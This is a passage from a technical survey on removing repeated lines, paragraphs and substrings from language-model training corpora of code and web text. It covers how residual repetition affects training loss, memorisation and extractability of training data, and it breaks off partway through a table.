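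#### Code within repositories

Chopra's figure is the most direct evidence on deduplicated code. It comes from the current files of the 306 randomly chosen repositories and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.8% to 5.1%. The minimum run of 128 bytes is roughly 32 tokens, close to the 35 tokens in Gabel and Su's table.

Chopra calls the 4.5% a lower bound. It leaves out shorter copies and everything a repository shares with other repositories, such as a function copied from another project. Licence headers may account for part of the 4.5%.

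#### Web text

RefinedWeb's 18% also measures the repetition that near-deduplication leaves. MinHash had already reduced the corpus by nearly 40%. Removing 18% of the rest leaves about 49% of the original text (0.6 × 0.82), which agrees with the paper's total of about half removed. The developers removed every copy of a repeated passage, so the 18% includes the copy that another developer might have kept.

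The same paper allows a rough estimate for The Pile, a mixed corpus that includes books and code. MinHash alone, as another team had applied it, reduced The Pile by 30%, while MinHash and substring removal together reduced it by 45%. If the two MinHash runs removed the same text, substring removal took out 15 / 70 = 21% of what MinHash had left. The two pipelines were similar but not identical, so the 21% is approximate.

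The number of remaining documents is a poor measure of repeated passages, because a document that loses a repeated passage still counts as one document. In *Olmo 3*, the suffix-array step after MinHash lowered the number of documents by about 1%, but this figure does not measure how much text the step removed.

Lee and colleagues ran MinHash and the substring search separately on the same original datasets:

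| Dataset | Documents that MinHash flagged | Tokens in repeated 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles) | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |

In the first three datasets, the substring search flagged a larger share than file-level matching did, which fits the calculation that file-level matching misses shared passages. File-level matching flagged the larger share in LM1B because 90% of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens and cannot contain a 50-token repeat, even if they are exact copies.

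The 7.18% for C4 includes repetition in documents that MinHash removes, so it does not measure what MinHash leaves behind. Lee and colleagues found that 77% of the documents MinHash removed from C4 also contained a repeated 50-token string. Subtracting one method's percentage from the other's would not give the remainder, because when MinHash removes one document of a pair, the passages in the surviving document may no longer have a copy anywhere.

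#### Near-copies that both searches miss

Some near-copies of whole pages also stay in C4 after MinHash. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined the version that Lee and colleagues near-deduplicated and still found such pages easily. They show four placeholder pages from a site for former school pupils that differ only in the names of a person and a school. They report that the edit distances between such pages are near the threshold that Lee and colleagues used.

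Two of these pages show why such pages survive deduplication. Each has 87 words, and they differ in 14, so their word-level edit similarity is 0.84. But the 14 words are spread over seven places and alter 42 of the 83 five-word shingles, which lowers the Jaccard similarity to about 0.33. Lee and colleagues required more than 0.8 on both measures, so the pair would not count as duplicates. The longest passage the pages share is 19 words, so a search for 50-token repeats would miss them too. An audit that marks repeats of at least 10 words would mark 32 of the 87 words on each page.

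#### Code across repositories

We found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of repeated blocks across the repositories of a deduplicated code corpus. In an early check, Chopra compared code from 1,495 changes with an unrelated repository in the same language and found that 0.5% of the source code could have come from that repository in pieces of at least 64 bytes. Each comparison used only one unrelated repository, and Chopra did not keep the log. A corpus contains millions of repositories, many of them related, so the share of code with a copy elsewhere in the corpus is likely to be much higher.

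Gabel and Su's figures cover thousands of projects, but they date from 2010 and leave out JavaScript and Python. Chopra suggests repeating the measurement on World of Code or Software Heritage, two large collections of public source code.

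## Removing repeated lines, paragraphs and substrings

If an audit finds a lot of repeated text, a developer can cut it out and keep the rest of each file. The methods range from stripping licence notices, which takes a few simple rules, to deleting any long run of tokens that occurs twice. Developers use the finer methods on web text, but they mostly remove only licence notices from code, because a program with a piece missing may no longer work.

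### Licence headers

A licence notice is usually in the first comment of a file. A program can find that comment and delete it if it contains words such as "copyright". *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus and reports removing such preambles from its code with rules taken from RedPajama, an earlier corpus.

This step works best before deduplication. Once it removes the notices from files A and C in the first example, the files are exact duplicates, and simple hashing finds them.

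The first comment can also contain useful information, such as what a Python file does or which operating systems a Go file should be compiled for. A careful rule therefore deletes only the lines of the notice. Before deleting them, the developer should record the author and licence. The MIT licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the code to include the notice. Without a record, nobody can trace a file in the corpus back to its owner.

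### Lines that recur above a count

To remove repeated lines, a program hashes every line, counts the hashes and deletes the lines whose count exceeds a limit. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes dividing web pages into buckets of 30 million and deleting any line that appeared more than six times in a bucket. This removed navigation menus and cookie warnings, but also good text that was frequently repeated. The developers kept the rule because their test results improved strongly.

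The limit is less strict than it looks because a line's copies are divided among the buckets. A corpus of 3 billion pages has 100 buckets. If a line has 100 copies spread at random, each bucket holds one on average, and almost all the copies stay. A line needs about 670 copies to have a 50% chance of exceeding the limit in any given bucket.

Smaller buckets need less computation but catch fewer repeated lines. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) proposes grouping pages by web domain instead of at random. Menus and slogans recur mostly within one site, so even a small group contains many of their copies. However, lines shared by different sites remain.

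Stricter rules remove far more. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that exact line matching removed about 55% of one version of the web corpus OSCAR. But counting repeated lines misses log and error messages, because every line contains a new time or number. Llama 3's developers used a separate filter for these, which measures how much of a line consists of repeated word sequences.

Removing lines by how often they repeat works poorly on code. In the four JavaScript files of the audit example, the closing brace is the only line that occurs more than six times. Llama 3's rule would remove it, which would break all four files, and leave both copies of `clamp` in place.

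### Paragraphs and Bloom filters

Paragraphs repeat by chance less often than lines do. *Dolma* removed 18.7% of paragraphs in a step that targets repeated boilerplate, such as the byline under every article by the same author.

The developers used a Bloom filter, a row of bits that LSHBloom also uses to store band values. The program reads the corpus once, adds each new paragraph to the filter and deletes any paragraph that matches one already added. This removes every exact copy after the first.

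The filter can also delete a paragraph that occurs only once. Suppose that one paragraph has set bits 2 and 7, and another has set bits 4 and 9. A new paragraph with positions 2 and 9 finds both bits at 1, and the program deletes it. With m bits, k positions per paragraph and n paragraphs already stored, the probability of such an error is about

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 positions and 14.4 bits per paragraph, the filter's error rate p is 0.001, the same rate *MAP-Neo* reports for a filter that holds whole Chinese documents. A filter for 10 billion distinct paragraphs would take up 18 gigabytes. Once it is full, a page with 20 new paragraphs has a 2% chance of losing at least one of them by mistake.

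If the same filter has to hold twice as many paragraphs as the developer planned for, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 5.6% per paragraph. This isn't visible in the output, but a developer can easily test for it by looking up a few thousand random strings and counting how many the filter marks as already seen.

For English text, *MAP-Neo* describes storing a 256-bit hash of each paragraph instead. Accidental matches almost never happen with this method, but it needs nearly 18 times as many bits per paragraph.

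*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, compares MinHash with BFF, a Bloom filter tool, and points out that they define duplicates differently. MinHash compares documents with each other, while BFF compares each document with the whole corpus, so BFF can also catch pages assembled from pieces of others.

*MAP-Neo* defines a paragraph as the text between two line breaks, which in code is a single line. Keeping only the first copy of each line would delete 19 of the 39 lines in the JavaScript example, including 11 of the 12 closing braces. Splitting at blank lines would suit code better, since `clamp` would then count as one unit.

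### Verbatim substrings

The most fine-grained method deletes any sufficiently long run of text that occurs twice, wherever it starts and stops, so it catches repeats that coarser methods miss. Although C4's creators had already removed repeated three-sentence spans, Lee and colleagues still found many repeats of 50 tokens or more, which may span only one or two sentences.

Lee and colleagues find the repeats with a suffix array, as in the audit, and delete each passage from one of the two documents that share it. Other developers changed the minimum length, the unit or the number of copies that stay:

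| Source | Shortest passage removed | Approximate length in tokens | Copies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 50 tokens | 50 | One |
| *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | 50 tokens | 50 | None |
| *MAP-Neo* | 50 characters | 14 | One |
| *Olmo 3* | 500 bytes | 110 | One or none |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes deleting every copy of repeated text. This is harmless when the text is a cookie warning, but a famous speech that many sites quote would disappear from the corpus.

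*MAP-Neo* cites Lee and colleagues for its minimum match length of 50, but it counts characters where they counted tokens. It reports 3.7 characters per token for English web text, so 50 characters is about 14 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that matches were very common below about 10 tokens, which is not much shorter, so the setting probably deletes many common phrases.

*MAP-Neo* also replaced the suffix array, because its text did not fit into one machine's memory. Its program hashes the 50 characters starting at each position of a text and marks every window whose hash has occurred before. This work is easy to divide among many machines, but it produces 32 bytes of hash for every character.

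In *Olmo 3*, the developers also deleted short pieces of unique text between repeated passages. They removed a whole stretch of text if it began and ended with repeated passages and such passages covered at least 80% of it. For example, two repeated passages of 600 bytes with 100 unique bytes between them cover 92% of the stretch, so the unique bytes are deleted too. With 400 unique bytes between them, they cover only 75%, and the unique bytes stay. The rule avoids leaving fragments such as a lone date between two halves of a page footer. The paper's main text reports that at least one copy of a repeated passage stays, which contradicts the appendix's description of removing all copies.

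Exact matching works poorly on noisy text. *MAP-Neo* did not use substring removal for Chinese because extraction from web pages often dropped a word or two, so copies differed slightly and cutting the matching parts left odd words behind. It instead split each document into sentence-like lines and deleted any line that closely resembled an earlier one in the same document. Two lines count as similar if their edit distance is less than a tenth of the shorter line's length, but lines under 15 characters must be identical. Two 40-character lines, for example, can be at most three edits apart.

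This rule would also be dangerous for code. The lines `x1 = scale * (a1 + offset)` and `x2 = scale * (a2 + offset)` differ in two of their 26 characters, so the program would delete the second.

### Running several stages in sequence

Large pipelines combine coarse and fine methods. The developers of *MAP-Neo* used exact matching, MinHash, paragraph removal and substring removal on English web text. Llama 3's developers removed repeated web addresses, then near-duplicate pages, then lines. *Dolma* and *Olmo 3* report how much each stage removed from their web pages:

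| Stage | *Dolma* | *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated web addresses | 53.2% of pages | – |
| Exact duplicates | 14.9% of the remaining pages | 67% of pages |
| Near-duplicates (MinHash) | – | 23% of the remaining pages |
| Paragraphs | 18.7% of paragraphs | – |
| Substrings | – | 14% of the remaining text |

In *Dolma*, about 40% of the pages remained after the first two stages. *Olmo 3* ran the exact stage twice, within each snapshot of the web, which removed 24% of the pages, and then across all snapshots, which removed another 43% of the original number. After all the stages, 9.7 billion of the 38.7 billion pages remained.

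The steps run in this order mainly to save time and memory. *Olmo 3* notes that exact deduplication is technically redundant, because MinHash would find the same copies, but it is so much faster that running it first saves time overall. MinHash then reduces the amount of text that a suffix array has to hold.

Running the coarse stages first also produces better text. Suppose a page of about 1,000 tokens has a copy in which five widely spaced words differ. With five-token shingles, their similarity is about 0.95, so MinHash would almost certainly remove the whole copy. If substring removal ran first, it would delete the long matching runs and leave a document of five isolated words.

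*Dolma* gives a further reason to remove repeated paragraphs last. Its pipeline also filters pages by quality and content, and a filter can misclassify a page with paragraphs missing.

### What cutting does to code

A substring pass pays no attention to where a function or a statement ends. The file `slider.js` from the audit example shows the result. Its function `clamp` also occurs in `volume.js`. With a minimum of 35 tokens, the length suggested by Gabel and Su's measurements, a pass that keeps the first copy changes the file as follows:

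```
=== slider.js, before ===
function clamp(x, low, high) {
  if (x < low) {
    return low;
  }
  if (x > high) {
    return high;
  }
  return x;
}

function moveSlider(slider, step) {
  slider.value = clamp(slider.value + step, slider.min, slider.max);
}

=== slider.js, after ===
moveSlider(slider, step) {
  slider.value = clamp(slider.value + step, slider.min, slider.max);
}
```

The cut removed the word `function` from the start of `moveSlider` because the same word follows `clamp` in both files. The remaining code has a syntax error and calls a function that no longer exists.

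If the function in `slider.js` were named `limit` instead of `clamp`, the match would start after the name. The file would begin with `function limit moveSlider(slider, step) {`, which leaves `limit` without a body. Long import lists are also at risk, since many files in a project begin with the same one. Cutting the list leaves code that uses libraries it never imports.

Shorter minimums do more damage. With *MAP-Neo*'s 50 characters, the loop header that `print.js` and `count.js` share is just long enough to match. The match includes the semicolon before it and the first two letters of the line after it, which are "co" in both files. In `count.js`, the cut produces this line:

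```
  let count = 0unt += lines[i].split(" ").length;
```

Cutting only whole lines would avoid broken words, but the file would still lose its loop header and keep the loop's closing brace. Cutting only whole functions would leave code that parses but calls functions that were removed.

The 80% rule in *Olmo 3* could remove text worth keeping if applied to code. When somebody copies a long function and fixes a bug in the middle, the fix is a short unique piece between two long repeated ones. The rule would delete the fix along with the repeated text around it, and the copy that survives elsewhere would still have the bug.

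It is unclear how much such damage harms a trained model. *MAP-Neo* provides indirect evidence, because a tokenizer setting accidentally reduced indentation to a single space. Scores on code fluctuated without the expected gains during the first phase of training, then improved significantly after the developers corrected the setting. The later phase also used more code and a newer code corpus, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a model trained on systematically damaged code may well learn to reproduce the damage.

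### Why code pipelines stop at whole files

Mou's *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* lists removing repeated substrings as future work, because it had helped with English but its value for code was unclear. The post also compares seven code datasets, from InCoder to The Stack, all deduplicated by whole file.

BigCode already had experience with deduplication when it took this position, because Mou had worked on it for BigScience. That project applied both whole-document matching and substring removal to its multilingual corpus, ROOTS. Whole-document matching removed at most 2.7% of the corpus, while substring removal removed between 10.6% and 32.3%.

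Later pipelines mostly follow this choice. *Dolma* and *Olmo 3* both describe removing repeated passages from web pages, but for code they start from versions of The Stack and describe no further removal of such passages. Chopra notes that only a substring pass would remove the 4.5% of repeated source code that remains within a typical repository, but does not recommend one to people who build code corpora.

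The caution seems justified, because a cut shrinks the text by a few percent but can break the rest of the file. On a web page, a cut usually leaves at worst an abrupt gap between two sentences.

### Alternatives to deletion

#### Excluding repeated text from the loss

A developer can leave a repeated passage in the file but not train the model to predict it. In training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how far its predictions were from the actual text. The developer can give each token a weight w:

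loss = − Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / Σ wᵢ

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. Ordinary training uses a weight of 1 for every token. If the weight is 0 for the second copy of `clamp`, the file stays intact, so the model still processes the function and can learn how `moveSlider` uses it, but it isn't trained again to reproduce it.

This method saves no computation, because the model still has to process the masked tokens. Chopra makes the same point about training only on the changed lines of a file. The method also needs a record of which tokens to mask, which the developer has to recreate if the tokens change.

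#### Changing how often documents appear

Deleting surplus copies is equivalent to giving them a sampling weight of zero. The SoftDedup method instead lowers the sampling weight of repeated data. In the simplest version of this idea, each of 20 copies of a file would get a weight of 1/20, so the model would train on one version of the file about once per pass through the corpus.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) also treats how many times each document appears as a choice, not just whether to keep it. *Olmo 3* applies this idea. Its developers first removed as much repetition from web pages as they could, then dropped the lowest-rated 40% of pages on each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They acknowledge that removing the repetition discards information, since pages with many copies tend to be slightly better, but the repetition in the final data is mostly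 of good pages.

Weighting whole files does little to reduce repeated blocks. If 170 of a file's 1,000 tokens are a licence notice, halving the file's weight also halves the weight of the other 830. Repeating files makes the problem worse. The *Olmo 3* training mix contains 409 billion tokens of code from a pool of 137 billion, so each file, with every block left in it, appears three times on average.

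#### Training on a window around each change

In corpora of code changes, an example often contains a file before and after an edit, and most of the file is the same in both. In Chopra's random sample, only 8.7% of the text in the changed files of a typical repository was new, and in mature repositories only 1.9%. Deleting the repeated versions would delete the edits the model is supposed to learn from.

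Chopra reports that the developers of StarCoder, a BigCode model, shortened 80% of the examples to the change and a window of up to 32 lines around it, so that the model would not spend computation on learning to copy. If somebody changes three lines in a 300-line file, the two full versions have 600 lines in total, while two extracts with 16 unchanged lines on either side of the change have 70. Unlike masking, this also avoids the computation needed to process the remaining lines.

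The extract can leave out an import or a definition that explains the edit, which is a reason to keep some full files. A more compact format stores the current code once and only the lines that each change added. For mature repositories, this reduces the corpus from 89 times the size of the current code to 5.9 times. But this format omits the deleted lines and the code around each change, so a model cannot learn from it what an edit replaced.

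### Choosing a method for each kind of corpus

The table combines these methods with the file-level settings from earlier sections. The masking step for code snapshots has the least evidence behind it. It is inferred from the damage that cutting does, so a developer should try it on a small model first.

| Corpus | What to do | Setting | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, current version only | Strip licence notices, near-deduplicate whole files, then mask long repeats in the loss | Five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7; mask repeats of at least 35 tokens, except the first copy | Files that parsed before no longer do, or the masked passages are mostly common idioms |
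| Code, every version as a full file | Near-deduplicate across versions and keep the newest | Threshold of 0.7, with versions sorted from newest to oldest | Far fewer than 94% of current versions survive; about half suggests that the sorting failed |
| Code edits | Keep every version and train on a window around each change | Up to 32 lines around the change, with the full file in about a fifth of examples | The length of most examples depends on the size of the file instead of the size of the change |
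| Web text | Remove exact copies, then near-duplicates, then repeated lines, paragraphs or substrings | Threshold of 0.8; substrings of at least 50 tokens, or lines that occur more than six times in 30 million pages | Sampled pages break off in mid-sentence, substring removal takes out far more than 14–18% of the text, or a Bloom filter recognises random strings |

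## What repeated text costs in training

A further cleaning step is worth building only if the text it removes would have made the model worse. Researchers measure this harm by comparing models trained on a corpus before and after deduplication, or by adding known amounts of repeated text to a clean corpus.

### Early comparisons

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter language models, one on the original C4, one on C4 after near-deduplication and one on C4 after substring removal. They trained each model for about two passes over its dataset. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

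On held-out C4 pages with no near-copy elsewhere in C4, the three models scored about the same. On pages with a near-copy in the original training set, the model trained on that set did better because it had seen the copies. Substring removal helped most clearly on Wikipedia articles, where it lowered perplexity by almost 3 points. Scores for a smaller model varied by only about 1 point. The model trained with substring removal also processed about 7% fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues trained only one large model per version of the dataset, but the results suggest that deduplication saved computation without making the models worse, and sometimes improved them.

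Kocetkov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on code in 2022, training 350-million-parameter models on Python files from The Stack with and without near-deduplication. They had already removed exact copies from every version of the data. The table shows the share of HumanEval and MBPP tasks that each model solved with one attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Licences | Near-deduplicated | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
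|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | No | 11.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Permissive | Yes | 13.9% | 37.0% | 15.9% | 54.7% |
| All | No | 13.1% | 36.7% | 17.4% | 53.6% |
| All | Yes | 16.6% | 44.0% | 23.0% | 61.0% |

Near-deduplication raised every score, even though the model trained on the deduplicated files went through each one about 2.4 times as often. All the models processed 236 billion tokens regardless of corpus size, and near-deduplication had shrunk the permissively licensed Python files from 191 to 80 gigabytes. On average, distinct code appeared about equally often in both runs, but near-deduplication spread the repeats more evenly. This suggests that the harm came from a minority of files with very many copies.

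### How the number of copies changes the harm

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of repeated text by training models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and 10% came from a small set of repeated documents. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied how many times the set appeared. For example, they could repeat 1% of the data ten times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

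Repeated text did a lot of harm when it was repeated a moderate number of times, but little when it was repeated only a few times or very many times. A model with 800 million parameters, trained with 0.1% of its data repeated 100 times, did about as well on new text as a model half its size.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorisation causes this peak. A model cannot memorise a large set that it sees only a few times, and a tiny set takes up little of its capacity. Between these extremes, it can memorise the set but has to use much of its capacity to do so. They illustrate the trade-off with rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half its size has 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorises the repeats and becomes as weak as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss in training is

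0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This value is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at new text. The harm also peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. A developer can therefore track the loss on a sample of repeated passages during training and treat a value near zero as a warning.

The models became especially bad at copying text from earlier in their input. With 3% repeated tokens, some models predicted a paragraph that occurred 11 times in a row only as well as models a third of their size. Their general loss rose much less, equivalent to making them at most 15% smaller. Weak copying could matter for code, because programs constantly reuse their own names. Hernandez and colleagues also trained models on Python, with half of the tokens repeated, and found a similar but noisier peak. They note that Python code may already contain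 more unintended repetition than ordinary text.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues revisited the question in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (June 2026), using training budgets that grow with the model. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. For every size except the largest, they also tried budgets from a quarter of this to four times as much.

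As in the 2022 study, 10% of the tokens were repeats. At the standard budget, the largest model processed 6.88 billion tokens, including 688 million repeats. These could be 69 million distinct tokens repeated 10 times, 4.4 million repeated 155 times, or 0.7 million repeated 1,000 times. Chudnovsky and colleagues mixed the copies randomly into the other documents and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens kept out of training.

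The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of copies. Across the 25 combinations of model size and budget, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0–4.2% over training without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The peak came at about 1,400 copies for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest. The length of training had little effect on its position. For a model with N parameters, the fitted trend is

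R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where R is the most harmful number of copies. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives about eight copies, but that is an extrapolation to a model 20 times as large as any they tested. Above about 62 billion parameters, the formula gives less than one copy, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign that the worst number of copies falls as models grow, and do not use it for exact predictions at very large sizes.

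The same kind of peak appears in a much simpler system, a linear regression that makes errors because it sees only some of the variables that determine the answer. Errors from independent examples partly cancel out, but every copy of one example has the same error, so copies reinforce it. But a very small repeated set can distort only a few of the regression's coefficients. The harm is greatest when the set is large enough to affect many coefficients and each example still has many copies. The peak may therefore be a general effect of copied data, although the regression leaves out most of what happens inside a language model.

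### Converting a higher loss into wasted computation

A 3% rise in loss matters because lowering the loss by that much can take a lot of extra computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues express the harm as compute-equivalent loss. To calculate it, they find how much computation a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss, divide this by the computation actually used, and subtract the result from 1.

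They first fitted a curve to six runs without repeats, one for each model size:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 2.365 is the loss that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. For the largest model, the conversion takes four steps:

1. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter and token, so C = 6 × 344 million × 6.88 billion = 1.42 × 10¹⁹.
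2. The curve gives a loss of 2.929 for a run without repeats, which is 0.564 above the floor.
3. Suppose that a run with repeats has a loss of 3.005, which is 0.640 above the floor. A run without repeats would reach this loss with a share (0.564 / 0.640)^(1/0.317) = 0.67 of the computation.
4. The compute-equivalent loss is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

In the published result for the most harmful number of copies, the largest model trained with repeats did only as well as a run without them that used 67% of the computation. The repeated tokens made up about 10% of the training data, so if they had merely been useless, they would have wasted about 10% of the computation. The repeats therefore also made the rest of the training less effective. The harm grew with model size, from 19% of the computation for the smallest model to 33% for the largest.

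The exact percentages are uncertain because the conversion magnifies small errors. The curve is off by up to about 0.015 for some of the runs without repeats. An error of that size in the second step would change the 67% to 62% or 73%. Chudnovsky and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting. The peak is better supported because it appeared across different model sizes and budgets.

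The two studies agree fairly well on how many copies do the most harm. For a model with 800 million parameters, the 2026 trend gives about 66 copies, close to the roughly 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022. The size of the harm is harder to compare. In the 2022 study, the model performed only as well as one half its size. This meant losing roughly half the computation, because both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens. That loss is greater than the 33% in the 2026 study, but the 2022 model was also larger.

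The main revision is to the training budget. Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the smallest models had far more tokens per parameter than the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues give the token count as 300 billion in their introduction and call the larger models undertrained. Hernandez and colleagues report 100 billion, which is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model, well above the standard 20.

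### Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating an entire corpus a few times does much less harm. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. One of their largest models made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

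They describe the falling value of repeats with a formula for the equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training for four passes over U distinct tokens has the same effect as training once on 3.7U distinct tokens, or 93% of the effect of using new text for every pass. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5U distinct tokens, or 66%, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16U.

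This result is consistent with the experiments on small repeated sets. A whole corpus is too large for a model to memorise in four passes, and four copies is far below the number that does the most harm to models of a few hundred million parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of passes, and is greater for larger models and smaller corpora. The formula by Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent this harm, because in it extra passes never make a model worse.

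Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes over repeated text can depend on model size. They repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text, mixed with general web text. A model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. With 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, although the run was half as long. A developer who chooses the number of passes with a small test model can therefore choose too many for a larger final model.

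Muennighoff and colleagues also provide evidence against one form of deduplication. They started with 178 billion tokens and removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another. This left 21 billion tokens, which they repeated four times. The resulting model did no better on 19 language tasks than one trained on unfiltered text. The rule deleted 88% of the data, including the unique text around each shared passage, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder methods. Filtering was more effective on a noisier dataset.

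### Texts with the same meaning

Repetition that MinHash cannot find may also affect larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of different texts. A text's gradient determines how training on it would change the model. The more similar two texts' gradients are, the closer training on both is to training on one of them twice.

Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 web texts and translated them, dropped words, or changed letters and capitals. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike. A text and its Chinese translation share almost no shingles, so a MinHash search would keep both.

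They estimate the effect with a simplified formula. If a model reads n documents that express K equally common meanings, the documents are worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

independent ones, where ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. With 10 million documents and 10 million meanings, this gives 9.1 million if ρ is 0.1 and 6.7 million if ρ is 0.5. The same corpus is therefore worth less to a model that recognises more of the shared meanings.

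The training experiment is less direct because Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise such texts, so they used exact copies as a worst case. They sampled at random, with repeats, from sets of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small sets did little harm to small models but increasingly harmed larger ones. However, the largest model processed ten times as many tokens as the smallest, so its training repeated each document more often. The study did not test code, where a function with renamed variables might have a similar effect.

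### From whole documents to lines and blocks

The experiments that control the number of copies all repeat whole documents or a whole corpus, so applying their results to licence notices and copied functions is an inference. Hernandez and colleagues list the study of repeated sentences and paragraphs as future work.

Experiments that remove repeated passages offer some evidence of how repetition affects training. Lee and colleagues found a gain on Wikipedia from substring removal, but that step also cut most of the text out of copied pages, so the gain may not come from removing shared passages alone. Llama 3's gain from deleting repeated lines is also hard to interpret, because menus and cookie warnings are poor training text even when they appear only once.

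*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes an experiment in which the developers copied passages of about 64 tokens to a later point in the same training input, to teach models to recall earlier text. At a repetition rate of 10%, the loss on held-out text rose by only 0.012, and the models became better at recall. At 22%, the loss rose by 0.024. But a model can predict this kind of repeat from the first copy. When a function recurs in separate files, the earlier copy is usually not in the same training input, so the model has to memorise the function to predict it in full.

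If the results for documents also hold for blocks, the number of copies matters as well as the total amount of repeated text. A licence notice with a million copies is short and easy to memorise, so it would mainly waste computation. Thousands of different functions with dozens or hundreds of copies each could do more harm, because together they would take up more of the model's capacity.

The total effect would probably be smaller than the worst-case 33%. Chopra found that 4.5% of the source code in a typical repository is repeated within it, which is less than half the share in that experiment, although copies in other repositories would add to it. The number of copies also varies in real code, so it isn't always at the most harmful level. Unlike copies of a document, copies of a block each follow different code, and none of these experiments measured whether that makes them harder to memorise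 or more harmful.

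## Residual repetition and memorisation

Models tend to reproduce repeated passages word for word, which is a risk when a passage contains a password, a private address or code whose owner restricts its use. Developers therefore also use deduplication to protect privacy. It greatly reduces copying overall, but is least effective for the passages repeated most often.

### Testing whether a model can complete a passage

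In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p followed by s, and the model outputs s when given p. In this test, the model always chooses the most likely next token, so the result is the same each time. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

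The test has four steps:

1. Take a passage of up to 500 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model everything except the last 50 tokens.
3. Let the model generate 50 tokens.
4. Count the passage as extractable only if all 50 match.

Fifty tokens are about 25 English words, so a short function or a password counts only if the model also reproduces the text around it exactly. The test can also miss copying of longer blocks. Files that share a licence notice continue with different code, so a model may reproduce one file's text when the test checks for another's. In one comparison on passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

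Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on The Pile, their training corpus. They counted copies with a suffix array and drew 1,000 passages for each combination of passage length and repeat-count range. Between 2 and 900 copies, the share of passages the models could complete from a prompt rose with the logarithm of the count, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies when it had 150 tokens of context. Making a model ten times as large added 19 percentage points to the share completed. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

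A model can easily complete some text it has never seen. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its completions were memorised.

This test measures a worst case, because an outsider usually doesn't have the beginning of the passage they want to extract. Carlini and colleagues contrast it with concurrent work by Kandpal and colleagues, who sought to explain why extraction attacks succeed by studying how repetition affects the amount of memorised text that models emit.

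### How much deduplication helps

Lee and colleagues measured copying without any prompt. They generated 100,000 texts with each of their three C4 models and counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token string from the training data.

| Training data | Tokens copied after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
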